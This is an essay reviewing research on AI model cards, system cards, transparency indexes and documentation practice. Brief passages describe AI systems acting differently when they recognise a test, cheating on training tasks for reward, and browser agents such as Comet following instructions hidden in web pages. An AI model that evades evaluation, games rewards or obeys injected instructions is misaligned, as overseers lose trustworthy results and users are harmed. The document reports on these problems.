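The philosopher Alex John London rejects the demand for explanations in medicine. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) reports his argument that doctors often rely on treatments without fully knowing how they work, and that it matters more to test carefully whether a treatment helps. On this view, a hospital should judge a model as it would a drug, by whether careful testing shows that it helps.

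Testing matters more than a plausible story about the model, but good test results may not carry over to a new setting. Theunissen and Browning describe a Google system that detected diabetic eye disease with about 90 percent accuracy on sharp, well-lit, centered images. In clinics, where many images were blurred or badly lit, it often failed and became a burden to the nurses. Grote cites a study of models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many relied on text markers, image edges or the position of the patient's shoulders, which have nothing to do with the disease. A doctor who could interpret the model would have noticed this before using it in a hospital with different X-ray equipment.

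Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that because deep networks are so inscrutable, it is broadly right to give explanations that people can understand, even if these are incomplete and do not follow the network's calculations. Such explanations may well suit an engineer looking for gross errors, who can test each suspicion on the model. They are less useful to the refused applicant, because she can't run the bank's model to find out whether the reason in her letter affected the decision.

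Grote supports a weaker form of Rudin's position. He doubts that very simple models are feasible for medical tasks such as reading images, and prefers to combine deep learning with interpretable parts. His example is a neural network for mammograms that compares cases in a way modeled on radiologists' reasoning.

Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions like the car loan, where the data are structured and a mistake can seriously harm someone. The objections are stronger for medical images. Whoever chose the bank's neural network should therefore have to show what that choice gained, as part of the design rationale.

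### Recording why developers made their choices

Theunissen and Browning argue that doctors need what they call an institutional explanation, which is close to design rationale. It covers what the designers were trying to achieve, how they worked with doctors, why they chose their measures of accuracy, and how they will look for failures after release. All of this would fit in a model card, as would a description of the training data. In their example, a doctor using a system that detects skin cancer from photographs knows it learned mostly from pictures of light-skinned people, so she can rely on it less for patients with darker skin, even though nobody has explained any single diagnosis to her.

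The counts of model cards are little help in judging how often developers include such reasons. None of the eleven categories in the *Atlas* covers why developers made a choice, so a card that names its training data scores the same whether or not it explains why the developers chose that data. The closest evidence is from Puhlfürß and colleagues, who found no discussion of trade-offs in the ten cards they read.

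*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the model card format itself for not documenting why developers chose particular learning algorithms, what they expect of them, or what evidence would challenge those expectations. It proposes a separate document, the Reward Report, named after the reward function, which defines what a system is trained to maximize.

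A Reward Report has six sections: system details, optimization intent, institutional interface, implementation, evaluation and system maintenance. Designers have to explain why they chose their performance measures, compare their approach with alternatives such as a hand-designed policy, and justify how often they retrain the system. If they monitor something without making it part of the goal, such as differences between demographic groups, they have to explain why. They also have to state whether the system explains its decisions, what those explanations are for, and how people can contest a decision. The bank could answer all of these questions without discussing any particular applicant.

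The last section has a changelog, where designers record each update and what prompted it. Gilbert and colleagues consider this the main difference from other documentation. It also helps when people invent written reasons afterward, as they can with explanations of black boxes. A bank might choose the 8 percent limit because a competitor used it, then invent the argument about expected losses when a regulator asks. If the changelog has a dated entry from before the launch, with the loss estimates attached, the regulator can check whether the estimates support the limit.

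Gilbert and colleagues wrote a Reward Report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with user feedback. They worked from Meta's published model cards and corresponded with the designers. Writing the report raised questions about how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public operation. A good answer to the second question would commit Meta to a standard before anything went wrong. But Gilbert and colleagues wanted to promote the format, so their report is not evidence that busy developers would write one themselves.

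A developer also cannot record every choice. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), an earlier version of the proposal, acknowledges that a reward function can take many forms and that expecting designers to spell them all out is unrealistic. For most models, documenting four choices would be enough: the training data, the decision threshold, the type of model and the decision to release it. For each, the developer could name the main alternative and the reason for rejecting it. If the rejected alternative was an interpretable model, the developer should also report its accuracy, as Rudin proposes.

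Behavior specifications already contain part of the design rationale for some chatbots. In these documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, a company sets out how its models should behave and which instructions take priority when they conflict, often with reasons. Someone whose request a chatbot has refused can look up the relevant rule and judge the reason for it. But the rule doesn't establish why the chatbot refused that request, because the refusal may have had another cause, and the model may break the rule in the next conversation. Rules about behavior also don't cover why the company chose its training data or what test results it considered good enough for release.

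## Why developers leave these parts out and what gets them written

Developers usually know why they chose a dataset or released a model, and could write the reasons down in a few minutes. Describing risks takes more work, but even developers who know how to do it sometimes don't. In interviews for *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 people who publish generative AI models on Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub how they decide what to document.

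All 17 developers interviewed lived in the US or the EU. Some worked at companies or universities and others on their own, and six had models with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They had volunteered for a study about documentation, so they probably care about it more than most developers do. The interviews show which reasons developers give, but not how common each reason is.

### Risks that are hard to measure

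A Hugging Face user study cited by Liang and colleagues found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write. One reason may be that developers prefer to document what they can easily measure. A developer who adapts language models for research told Tang and colleagues that he would pick whichever factor was easiest to quantify. He thought reliability was worth reporting because it has established measures. Toxicity and bias seemed "way too hard" to him because, like sarcasm, they differ between cultures.

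Another developer tested his image-and-text model for gender, race and age bias with FairFace, a public benchmark. The benchmark was easy to add to his code and let people compare his model with others. He did not report how often the model made things up, because he rarely saw companies use benchmarks for that.

Tang and colleagues point out that researchers do measure toxicity and bias across cultures, so these developers were relying on their own impression of how hard the task is. But many developers do lack the skills. A member of an academic group that built a language model said that people who build models aren't necessarily trained to evaluate such harms and don't know where to start. His colleagues looked for bad output by chatting with the model. This didn't tell them how often it invented facts, so their documentation could only warn that models of this kind tend to do so.

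Specialists can fill this gap. The developer who used FairFace worked at a company with an ethics team, which tested whether the model could be made to produce offensive output and helped write the section on bias and risks, the only section the developers did not write themselves. One card from a team with similar support describes a test that gave the model a photo of a person and prompted it to write a résumé, a dating profile or an account of a recent arrest. The card also discloses that the model will offer a medical diagnosis if asked.

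### Unknown uses and unclear responsibility

Developers of general-purpose models also find it hard to predict how people will use them. One developer could say exactly what his earlier model, which detected empathy in text, was for, but he could only guess at how a generative model might be misused. He asked colleagues to try it and then turned to his company's legal consultants, who told him about misuses he had not thought of. The difficulty may therefore be smaller than it looks, since talking to people in another field gave him something to write.

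Even developers who know about a risk may think that documenting it is somebody else's job. One developer knew that his model might treat men and women differently but didn't report this, because the training dataset was public and he assumed that other people were checking it. Another used the model card to tell users to test the model again in their own application.

Sometimes the writer doesn't have the facts. McMillan-Major and colleagues note that the people who add a dataset to Hugging Face's library may not have created it.

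### Little reward for the work

Employers give developers few reasons to document risks. Amy Winecoff and Miranda Bogen reviewed 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 empirical studies for *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*. They found that organizations typically don't prioritize documentation unless a regulation or a client requires it. Developers often think it counts less toward promotion than product work, and the people who write it may not be those who benefit most. Chang and Custis (2022), as summarized by Tang and colleagues, also found that weak incentives and limited organizational support commonly hinder documentation.

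Developers in a hurry leave questions unanswered rather than look for the information. They also often forget the details of decisions they didn't write down at the time. Forgetting probably affects design rationale most, because developers can rerun a test years later but can't recover a forgotten reason by examining the model.

Readers offer little encouragement either. Two interviewed developers had worked on teams that documented bias and limitations at length. One never heard from users about that section, and the other found that people approved of it but didn't think it necessary. A developer of models for creative writing said his users tend to skip the documentation and ask on Discord, a chat platform, what the model does.

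A developer at a startup said he tests a model extensively when paying customers want proof that it works for a use they care about, but reports only standard benchmarks for the models his company gives away. He believed it was technically possible to measure a model's bias and its tendency to make up facts, but his company wanted to show first that its models were efficient.

Occasionally one motivated person is enough. The academic group documented its model's environmental effects systematically because it had a member dedicated to the subject.

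### Reasons to keep quiet

Some developers expect to lose something by admitting a risk. One asked Tang and colleagues why anyone would share a model's weaknesses when they could praise its potential. Others worry about the law. Those who trained a model on copyrighted material may give the size of the dataset but withhold details that could reveal a violation. Companies also have trade secrets to protect.

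The creative-writing developer asked who would be liable if someone misused his model. He wanted a license that frees him of all responsibility, and he argued that documentation doesn't prevent any risk because he can't control who abuses the model. His argument is fair for deliberate abuse, but if the card described a fault, a careful user could avoid it.

Fear of liability also encourages copying. One developer's team pasted the same disclaimer into every card it produced to tell people it was not liable for anything. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* that developers tend to start from somebody else's card rather than the standard template. Winecoff and Bogen report that developers inside companies similarly reuse text about a different system. A pasted disclaimer fills the section on risks with almost no effort, and usually nobody checks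 it against the model.

### What the "model card" label achieves

Hugging Face labels every model's README file "Model Card" and offers training materials on how to write one. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023; preprint 2022), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues examined whether developers follow the original model card proposal. They collected 132 documents: 50 cards for popular Hugging Face models, 24 model cards from GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 GitHub README files that did not mention model cards.

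The researchers turned the proposal into 22 yes-or-no questions and revised the wording until different raters mostly agreed. One researcher then answered the questions for every document, usually without following links to papers. A "yes" meant only that the information was there, not that it was correct or complete.

For 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half of the documents had the information. About 35 percent discussed bias or ethics, and 32 percent named situations in which people should not use the model. Fewer than 10 percent explained how the developers had dealt with ethical issues, and equally few backed up the discussion with measurements.

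Only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards discussed ethics or bias. On average, these cards contained about as much information as the GitHub files that weren't labeled as model cards. Cards from companies were better, as were those from GitHub developers who had chosen to write one. Calling a file a model card therefore seems to make little difference to what it contains. The better cards probably came from developers who already wanted to write a proper card or whose employers required one.

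Software that automates the easy parts has not been widely adopted either. Google's Model Card Toolkit, released in 2020, can copy statistics and test results from a developer's code into a card. Bhat and colleagues found only one GitHub repository with a card made with it.

### Prompting developers while they work

Bhat and colleagues thought that developers needed encouragement while building a model, rather than afterward. They built DocML, an add-on for JupyterLab, a program data scientists use to write code and notes in one document called a notebook.

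DocML opens a panel next to the notebook that lists the sections of a model card. When developers move the cursor over a heading, they see a short description of what belongs there, and they can click links to good examples. When they edit a section, DocML creates a space for the text inside the notebook. When they export the finished card, DocML lists any sections that are still empty.

DocML also links the card to the code. It identifies stages such as data cleaning, training and evaluation from the functions in each piece of code, and developers can correct its mistakes. Someone checking the card's description of data cleaning can then go directly to the relevant code. If the description doesn't match the code, the developer still has to correct the text by hand.

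#### The study with 16 data scientists

Eight people used DocML and eight worked without it. All 16 learned about the model card proposal beforehand. They received a notebook and an incomplete card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose one of two models and complete its documentation, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card.

Three people in the DocML group wrote about ethics, and nobody in the other group did. One listed the sensitive data the model used and described how it might affect two groups of people. The other two recorded that the model used race and ethnicity. But because of a technical fault, one of those two couldn't open DocML until the end of the second task, so the tool may not have prompted that passage.

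Even with all three included, the result could be chance. If three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, a random split would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten.

DocML did not make the cards more accurate. The group using it corrected nine of 24 contradictions (three per person), and the other group corrected ten of 24. DocML did help people find the right code, and most of its users kept the notebook and the card consistent, while most of the other group did not.

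The group without DocML had just learned what a model card should contain, but they still spent their time on training settings and test results. Knowing the format was not enough to make them write about ethics. Bhat and colleagues accept that a laboratory study can't properly test prompts, because every participant has just been reminded about model cards. Prompts might work better on developers who have forgotten about model cards, or developers might just dismiss them.

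#### Whether noticing a problem leads to action

Winecoff and Bogen describe several ways documentation could change what happens inside a company. Other teams could learn what a model is unsuitable for, engineers and lawyers could use the documentation in discussions with each other, and developers might have to justify their choices. But Winecoff and Bogen found little direct evidence that documentation improves how organizations manage AI.

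In one experiment in the review, participants given a dataset's documentation were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting, although those without it often recognized similar concerns when the researcher asked. Both groups struggled to come up with a concrete plan. In a more encouraging study of Wikipedia communities, people who documented a system together and discussed whose interests it served made better-informed decisions about its design.

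### Adding cards to 42 popular models

Developers might write fuller cards if they thought this would attract users. In November 2022, Liang and colleagues tested whether fuller cards do. They selected 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each. The cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes apiece. The team uploaded 26 of them in one week and 16 the next, and randomly chose 92 similar models for comparison.

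They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the upload. Downloads may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to a card, so they used a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the change for the comparison models from the change for the models with new cards over the same weeks.

| Batch | Change with new cards (95% confidence interval) | Change in comparison models |
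|---|---|---|
| 26 models | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% |
| 16 models | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | No significant change |

In the smaller batch, the difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.01). In the larger batch, the estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points (2.2 minus 2.4). The paper gives no combined estimate.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but the holiday fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads. The other batch had only 16 models, so a few that became popular for unrelated reasons could have produced much of the 29 percent. The experiment is therefore some evidence that cards attract users, but it doesn't reliably measure the size of the effect.

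It also can't separate the effect of the risk sections from that of the rest of the card. People may have downloaded a model because the card now explained how to run it. A developer who only wants more downloads could add instructions and leave out the risks.

The 40 minutes per card may be the more useful result. At that speed, one person working full time would need about 65,000 hours, or 36 years, to write cards for all 97,940 Hugging Face models in Erfan and colleagues' count. If developers wrote the cards for their own models, it would take them less than an hour per model. However, the employee was describing other people's models, and 40 minutes is rarely enough to test a model for bias. Someone working at that speed can collect known facts and name foreseeable risks, but can't add new test results or reasons the developers never published.

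### Letting a language model write the card

Liu and colleagues tried to save developers even that time with CardGen, software that writes a card from the paper that introduced a model and the README file for its code. It answers 31 questions, each in four steps:

1. A language model splits the question into smaller ones.
2. It picks the sections of the two documents that are most likely to contain the answer, and drafts an answer from its own general knowledge.
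3. CardGen uses this draft only as a search query, to find passages that resemble it.
4. The language model writes the final answer from those passages.

For the question on bias, risks and limitations, the instructions tell the language model to take the role of a practical ethicist.

For each of 50 models, human evaluators compared the existing human-written card with seven that CardGen generated using different language models. The scores appear to be average ranks among the eight cards, with 8 the best. CardGen with Claude 3 Opus scored 7.28 for completeness, compared with 1.92 for the human-written cards. The human-written cards scored slightly higher for accuracy, at 6.66 to 6.56.

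By GPT-4's estimate, the retrieved passages supported the answers about risk less well than the summaries of test results. With GPT-3.5, CardGen scored 55 out of 100 for bias, risks and limitations and 83 for the summaries. With Claude 3 Opus, it scored 71 and 85. Unsupported statements about risk may well be true, but they came from the language model rather than the developers. Today's language models would probably invent less, but they still couldn't supply real results for bias tests that developers never ran.

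#### MetaGAI

*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer language models on writing cards for 2,541 AI models and datasets, each with a paper, a GitHub repository and a Hugging Face page. To produce reference cards from all three sources, one language model found the relevant passages, three others wrote drafts, and an editor model checked the drafts against the sources and merged them. The ten tested models then wrote their own cards from the paper alone.

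Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct did best on model cards. It scored an average of 4.55 out of 5 from three language-model judges and filled in 79 percent of the fields that the reference cards covered. GPT-5-Mini scored 4.28 but filled in only 22 percent. The comparison may favor Qwen, because the same Qwen model had found the passages for the reference cards and a larger Qwen model was one of the judges.

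On average, the ten models filled in more than 70 percent of the fields for plain facts, such as model details, but fewer than half of those for ethical considerations. Leaving the ethics fields blank may be better than filling them in. When Zhang and colleagues compared the three drafts behind each reference card, the passages on ethics were unusually alike, with an average similarity of 0.85 on a scale where 1 means identical. This was mostly because the sources contained little or nothing on ethics and all three language models wrote similar placeholder text, rather than because they agreed on a real ethical issue.

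If developers publish text like this, readers will see a fluent ethics section and assume that somebody thought about the harms. Researchers who count sections by keyword will include it, and removing exact duplicates won't filter it out if the wording varies. A blank section is more useful, because readers can at least see that they need to look elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues want people to treat generated cards as drafts and check them. Software could go further by leaving the ethics section blank when the sources don't cover ethics and asking the developer to write it. RiskRAG's draft reports at least give developers specific risks to accept or reject. The reasons behind decisions are even harder to generate. Winecoff and Bogen warn that developers will have to keep writing these parts by hand, so they are the most likely to go out of date.

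### Effort, knowledge or incentive

Testing a model for harm is a bigger obstacle than writing the card, and software that speeds up the writing doesn't make the testing any easier. CardGen made cards far more complete, but it had no new facts about risks to put in them, and hardly anyone on GitHub used Google's toolkit for writing cards.

Lack of knowledge explains more of the omissions. The company's ethics team produced a risk section that the developers could not have written alone, while the academic group, which had no such team, could only give a general warning. But many omissions are not due to a lack of expertise. For example, any participant in the DocML study could have noted that the model used race.

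Companies can pay for the expertise to write these parts, and do so when a customer asks, so they probably leave them out mainly because they lack an incentive. Competition may discourage them further, since Chakraborti and colleagues found less risk documentation for models that scored higher on a public leaderboard. For academic groups and hobbyists who want to describe risks but don't know how, ready-made tests would help more than another template.

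This judgment relies heavily on interviews, because none of DocML, the 42 new cards or CardGen changed what developers stand to gain or lose by admitting a risk. A platform could change those incentives and measure the result. McMillan-Major and colleagues describe GEM, a project for evaluating text-generation models that requires documentation with every submission. Hugging Face could require a risk section from a random half of the models that qualify for its trending list and pay people to read the cards from both halves closely, since some developers would meet the requirement by pasting in a disclaimer.

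## What AI companies disclose about their flagship models

The largest AI companies can run tests that hobbyists and academic groups don't know how to run, so omissions from their documents are more likely to be deliberate. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures these omissions in the most detail, scoring each company on its flagship model, which is roughly the most important model it offers at the time.

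### How the Index works

Wan and colleagues wrote 100 questions for the 2025 edition, each worth one point. Thirty-four are "upstream" questions about what went into the model, such as data, labor and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and what the company did about them. The other 36 are "downstream" questions about what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

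The team asked each of 23 companies for a report on its flagship model as of May 2025. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team then added six companies it considered too significant to leave out, and wrote their reports itself from public documents.

An AI agent searched for information on the same six companies. For five of them, it found more than the team did, although people still had to discard its irrelevant finds. Most of what the team had missed was downstream information scattered over many web pages, which an ordinary reader would probably miss too.

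Two team members scored every answer independently and agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 scores. The companies then saw their results and could respond. On average, they clarified or added to about 19 answers, which raised their scores by almost 10 points. Some of this information had never been public, so a company's system card may contain less than the company's score suggests.

Companies get points for disclosure regardless of how safe their models are, so a company that published alarming test results would earn the same point as one that published excellent results.

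### The 2025 scores

| Company | Score out of 100 | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | Index team |
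| xAI | 14 | Index team |

The mean is 40.69. (Wan and colleagues also give 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but the mean works out only with 46 and 31.)

IBM earned all 34 upstream points, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that how much a company discloses depends mainly on how much it cares about transparency, since disclosure is voluntary and IBM was able to do it. This is partly right, but IBM probably also had less to lose by disclosing. It put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, and a company that has spent far more to get ahead of its rivals has a stronger reason to keep its methods secret. Companies whose models seem to have taken the most computing power disclosed the least about it.

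Five of the companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of the most advanced models. All five scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic are especially alike, with the same result on 85 of the 100 questions.

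Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. Some of that gap comes from the method, because outsiders can't find unpublished information such as an organization chart. But six of the questions cover things that must be public to count, such as downloadable weights or a log of changes to the model. On those, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six and the others averaged 3.5, so the companies that didn't take part also seem somewhat less open in general.

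### Risks and mitigations

Ten of the questions are about the model's risks and the measures the company took against them before release. Eight of these form a sequence in which the later questions are harder to satisfy.

| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| The outside parties it contracted to test for risks | 5 |
| Results of its own risk tests, published at release | 4 |
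| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| The mitigations it applied after the main training | 8 |
| Which risk each mitigation addresses | 5 |
| Evidence of how well the mitigations work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the mitigation tests | 0 |

Most of the companies name risks and mitigations, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence that their mitigations work, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests behind that evidence. Google listed its mitigations without linking them to risks or reporting their effect. By contrast, 12 of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while results on risks could be used in a lawsuit.

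The companies averaged 75 percent on five questions about safeguards for use after release, compared with 37 percent on questions about mitigations in the model itself. Most of the post-release questions cover what a company offers or recommends to its customers. Meta scored 80 percent on these five questions and zero on model mitigations. Popular model cards on Hugging Face have the same imbalance, since their most common kind of mitigation is advice to developers who build on the model.

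IBM gives a good example of specific risk disclosure. It reports scores for seven harms on a test called ATTAQ, where higher is better, ranging from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception. A customer who handles medical records can see which score matters to them and ask IBM about it. But the results that Wan and colleagues reproduce are for Granite 3.0, and the flagship model in the Index was Granite 3.3.

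The question most relevant to why a company releases a model is about its risk thresholds, the levels of risk at which it would withhold a model or test it further. Seven companies disclosed theirs. A threshold is useful design rationale because the company commits to it in advance, and outsiders can later compare it with the test results.

Companies also differ in how they explain their refusals. Google declined to answer 30 questions and sometimes gave a specific reason, such as that details of its training data could help someone poison it. Anthropic answered 27 questions with the same sentence about proprietary information. Readers can see from both companies' responses that information is missing, but they can dispute only the specific reasons Google gave.

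### Whether companies disclose less than before

The average score fell by 17 points in a year, from 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by four members of the Index team, reports the drop in its headline, though it mentions that the criteria had changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a separate annual survey of the field, also lists the decline among its findings.

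Most of the fall comes from a change in which companies were scored. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a drop of about 6 points, or a third of the overall fall. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the five companies that left had averaged more than 60.

Changes to the questions could account for those 6 points. Wan and colleagues kept only nine questions unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. They made several stricter and a few easier. A company could lose a few points on harder questions while disclosing just as much as before.

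Two of the nine companies, Mistral and Anthropic, also stopped writing their own reports. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, and its flagship had also changed from a downloadable model to a closed one. Anthropic lost only 5 points. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, despite the harder questions.

Meta and OpenAI each disclosed less about some subjects for their newer models than for their older ones. In 2024, Meta listed the kinds of behavior it had tried to prevent in Llama 2, including help with crime, hateful content and unqualified medical advice. It published no such list for Llama 4. In the system card for GPT-4, OpenAI described how reviewers and automated systems caught people who broke its rules, and how it warned, suspended or banned them. Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement in the card for o3, from which they quote a line about refusing to generate certain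 images. OpenAI also stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power.

These are real losses, but Wan and colleagues chose them as examples and don't report how common they were. They also found improvements. For example, eight of the 13 companies now disclose how they protect their model weights from theft. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had promised the US government they would protect their weights, and found that 11 had published nothing about doing so.

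Participation also fell. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, 14 companies (74 percent of those contacted) submitted a report for the 2024 edition, compared with seven (30 percent) in 2025.

Meta and OpenAI became less open about particular matters, and fewer companies were willing to take part, but the evidence doesn't support a 17-point decline across the industry. The rise from 37 points in 2023 to 58 in 2024 is also a doubtful measure of progress, because companies could submit their own reports for the first time in 2024.

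No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The scores therefore apply to models that most of these companies have since replaced, so newer evidence has to come from the documents themselves.

### What a system card contains

The original model card was supposed to fit on one or two pages. In September 2026, Campsie, Hall and wisdom collected 22 model and system cards from AI companies for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words, roughly two hours of reading. Anthropic's were the longest on average. OpenAI's longest was the GPT-6 Astra card, at 28,000 words according to *Model Cards*, the Free Systems website that grew out of the project.

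New cards also come out often. The website lists seven Anthropic models released from April through September 2026. Campsie and colleagues tried to fit the most useful facts about each model onto a trading card, an unusual format but a reasonable response to the problem.

Disclosures vary by company. Mamirov and colleagues compared documents from late 2025 and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations. These included attempts by several outside organizations to make the model misbehave, and tests for deception, flattery and the ability to help with biological weapons or hacking. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 was the most detailed about the system as a whole. It covered the risks of letting the model act on its own, whether it cheated on tasks to earn rewards in training, and its possible welfare. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 had detailed sections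 on training data, architecture, sustainability and safety.

These subjects largely reflect the companies' biggest worries, misuse and loss of control. Some older concerns get less attention. Stanford HAI's 2026 survey found that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI, which includes fairness and privacy.

A more recent card, for ChatGPT Images 2.5, describes safeguards in some detail. A monitor checks each finished image before the user sees it and blocks any that break the rules, so the card records both the measure and who applies it. OpenAI also explains why it changed its tests. After studying how harm happens in the product, it began assessing the risk of a harmful result rather than only matching images to a list of forbidden categories. But OpenAI gives no checkable figure where it writes that it has "continuously improved" its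 safety classifier and policies.

Long cards can still leave out basic facts. In the 2025 Index, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points on four questions about the model itself, which cover its size, architecture and any models it derives from. Many of these companies publish a card or a technical report, but Wan and colleagues found that such documents generally omit this information.

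Long model cards are also hard to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that companies often run different tests, and may use different versions, tools or settings even when they run the same benchmark. Test results also may not carry over to ordinary use, because some models can recognize a test and behave differently. Anthropic discloses this problem and warns that it lowers confidence in the company's own results, a kind of statement about remaining risk that model cards usually lack.

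How well a company seems to document its models depends partly on the model and questions a researcher chooses. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models from 13 providers on 21 documentation questions based on the EU's AI Act. The average was 64 percent, much higher than in the Index. Apertus 70B, which its Swiss developers designed with the Act in mind, came first with 38 of 42 points. OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS models got 31 points, or 74 percent, while the company's flagship had earned 35 percent in the Index. OpenAI may well document its downloadable models more fully than the ones it sells, but the two sets of questions differ too much to compare the scores directly.

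### Late, thin and missing cards

The first people to use a model can't consult a model card published weeks later. Stanford HAI reports that Google released both the model card and the technical report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late. British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report.

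xAI is harder to judge. Campsie and colleagues call the card for Grok 4.6, which came out in August 2026, the first extensive documentation for any Grok model. That fits with xAI's 14 points in the Index, which assessed Grok 3. But xAI was among the top scorers when Mamirov and colleagues graded documentation with software in late 2025. They reported no check against human graders, so the Index score is probably more reliable for the period it covers.

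Image and video generators often have no model card. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, examined the public documents for 14 widely used generators. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no card. Of the generators that had one, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections specifically on child safety and abuse material. The other companies may have safeguards they don't describe, but producing such material is one of the most obvious ways to misuse an image generator.

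### Agents

Even a good model card may not cover the product that people use. AI agents, for example, carry out tasks with limited supervision by browsing websites, editing files or sending messages. Most run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model to which another company has added tools, memory and instructions, so they can fail in ways that tests of the model alone would not reveal.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Only four had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also build the underlying model. One of the paper's case studies counts two, leaving out Codex and Claude Code.

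The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 agents, and 135 of the 240 items (56 percent) were missing. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. Claude Code was the only agent with all eight kinds of information. Manus and Moonshot AI's agent had one each.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety information missing |
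|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 60% |
| Agents for business workflows | 13 | 66% |

The gaps are worrying for browser agents, which read web pages that anyone can write. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a page and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. In 2025, security researchers found several weaknesses in Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, that allow such attacks. Comet doesn't ask for approval once a user has given it a task. Perplexity has published research on defending against these attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

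Companies that sell agents to businesses tend to document security and data protection instead. HubSpot, whose customers build their own agents from templates, lists its certifications in both areas. It also names the firm that tested its system by trying to break into it, but doesn't disclose the method or results.

Staufer and colleagues did not test any agents, and some developers may have safety results they keep private. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry. Only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments, so a few of the gaps may be uncorrected mistakes. The survey is almost a year old, and companies have released many agents since.

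### What companies report after release

When a company writes a model card before release, it can only predict what harm the model might cause. To find out what happened after release, outsiders need reports on how people use the model and what goes wrong.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) used more than 150 documents to assess whether 13 organizations publish this kind of information. Smith (2026) lists the organizations in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, and nine of them are also in the Transparency Index. The Index's two lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney, are not among the 13, so the report may make the industry look somewhat better than it is.

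The assessment covers four practices: sharing information on usage, supporting research on effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing feedback from users. The leading companies made significant progress on usage and moderate progress on the other three. The remaining companies made limited progress on incidents. The web page lists their progress on usage as "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another. These ratings measure change since 2025, so a company that started from almost nothing could make good progress and still publish very little.

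The public knows more than ever about what people use AI for and how it may affect jobs, but it doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies report child sexual abuse material that people upload or generate, but Partnership on AI found that nobody outside the companies knows how often other kinds of misuse occur. Companies collect more feedback on security flaws than on other safety problems.

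This limits what even a careful reader can learn from a system card. If a company lists fraud as a risk and describes a filter against it, the best evidence of whether the filter works would be a count of the fraud cases it missed.

### A card that publishes error rates

OpenAI recently published a much more informative card for a smaller model. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material. The classifier can find new abuse images, unlike the method platforms already use, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. OpenAI offers it free to organizations it has vetted.

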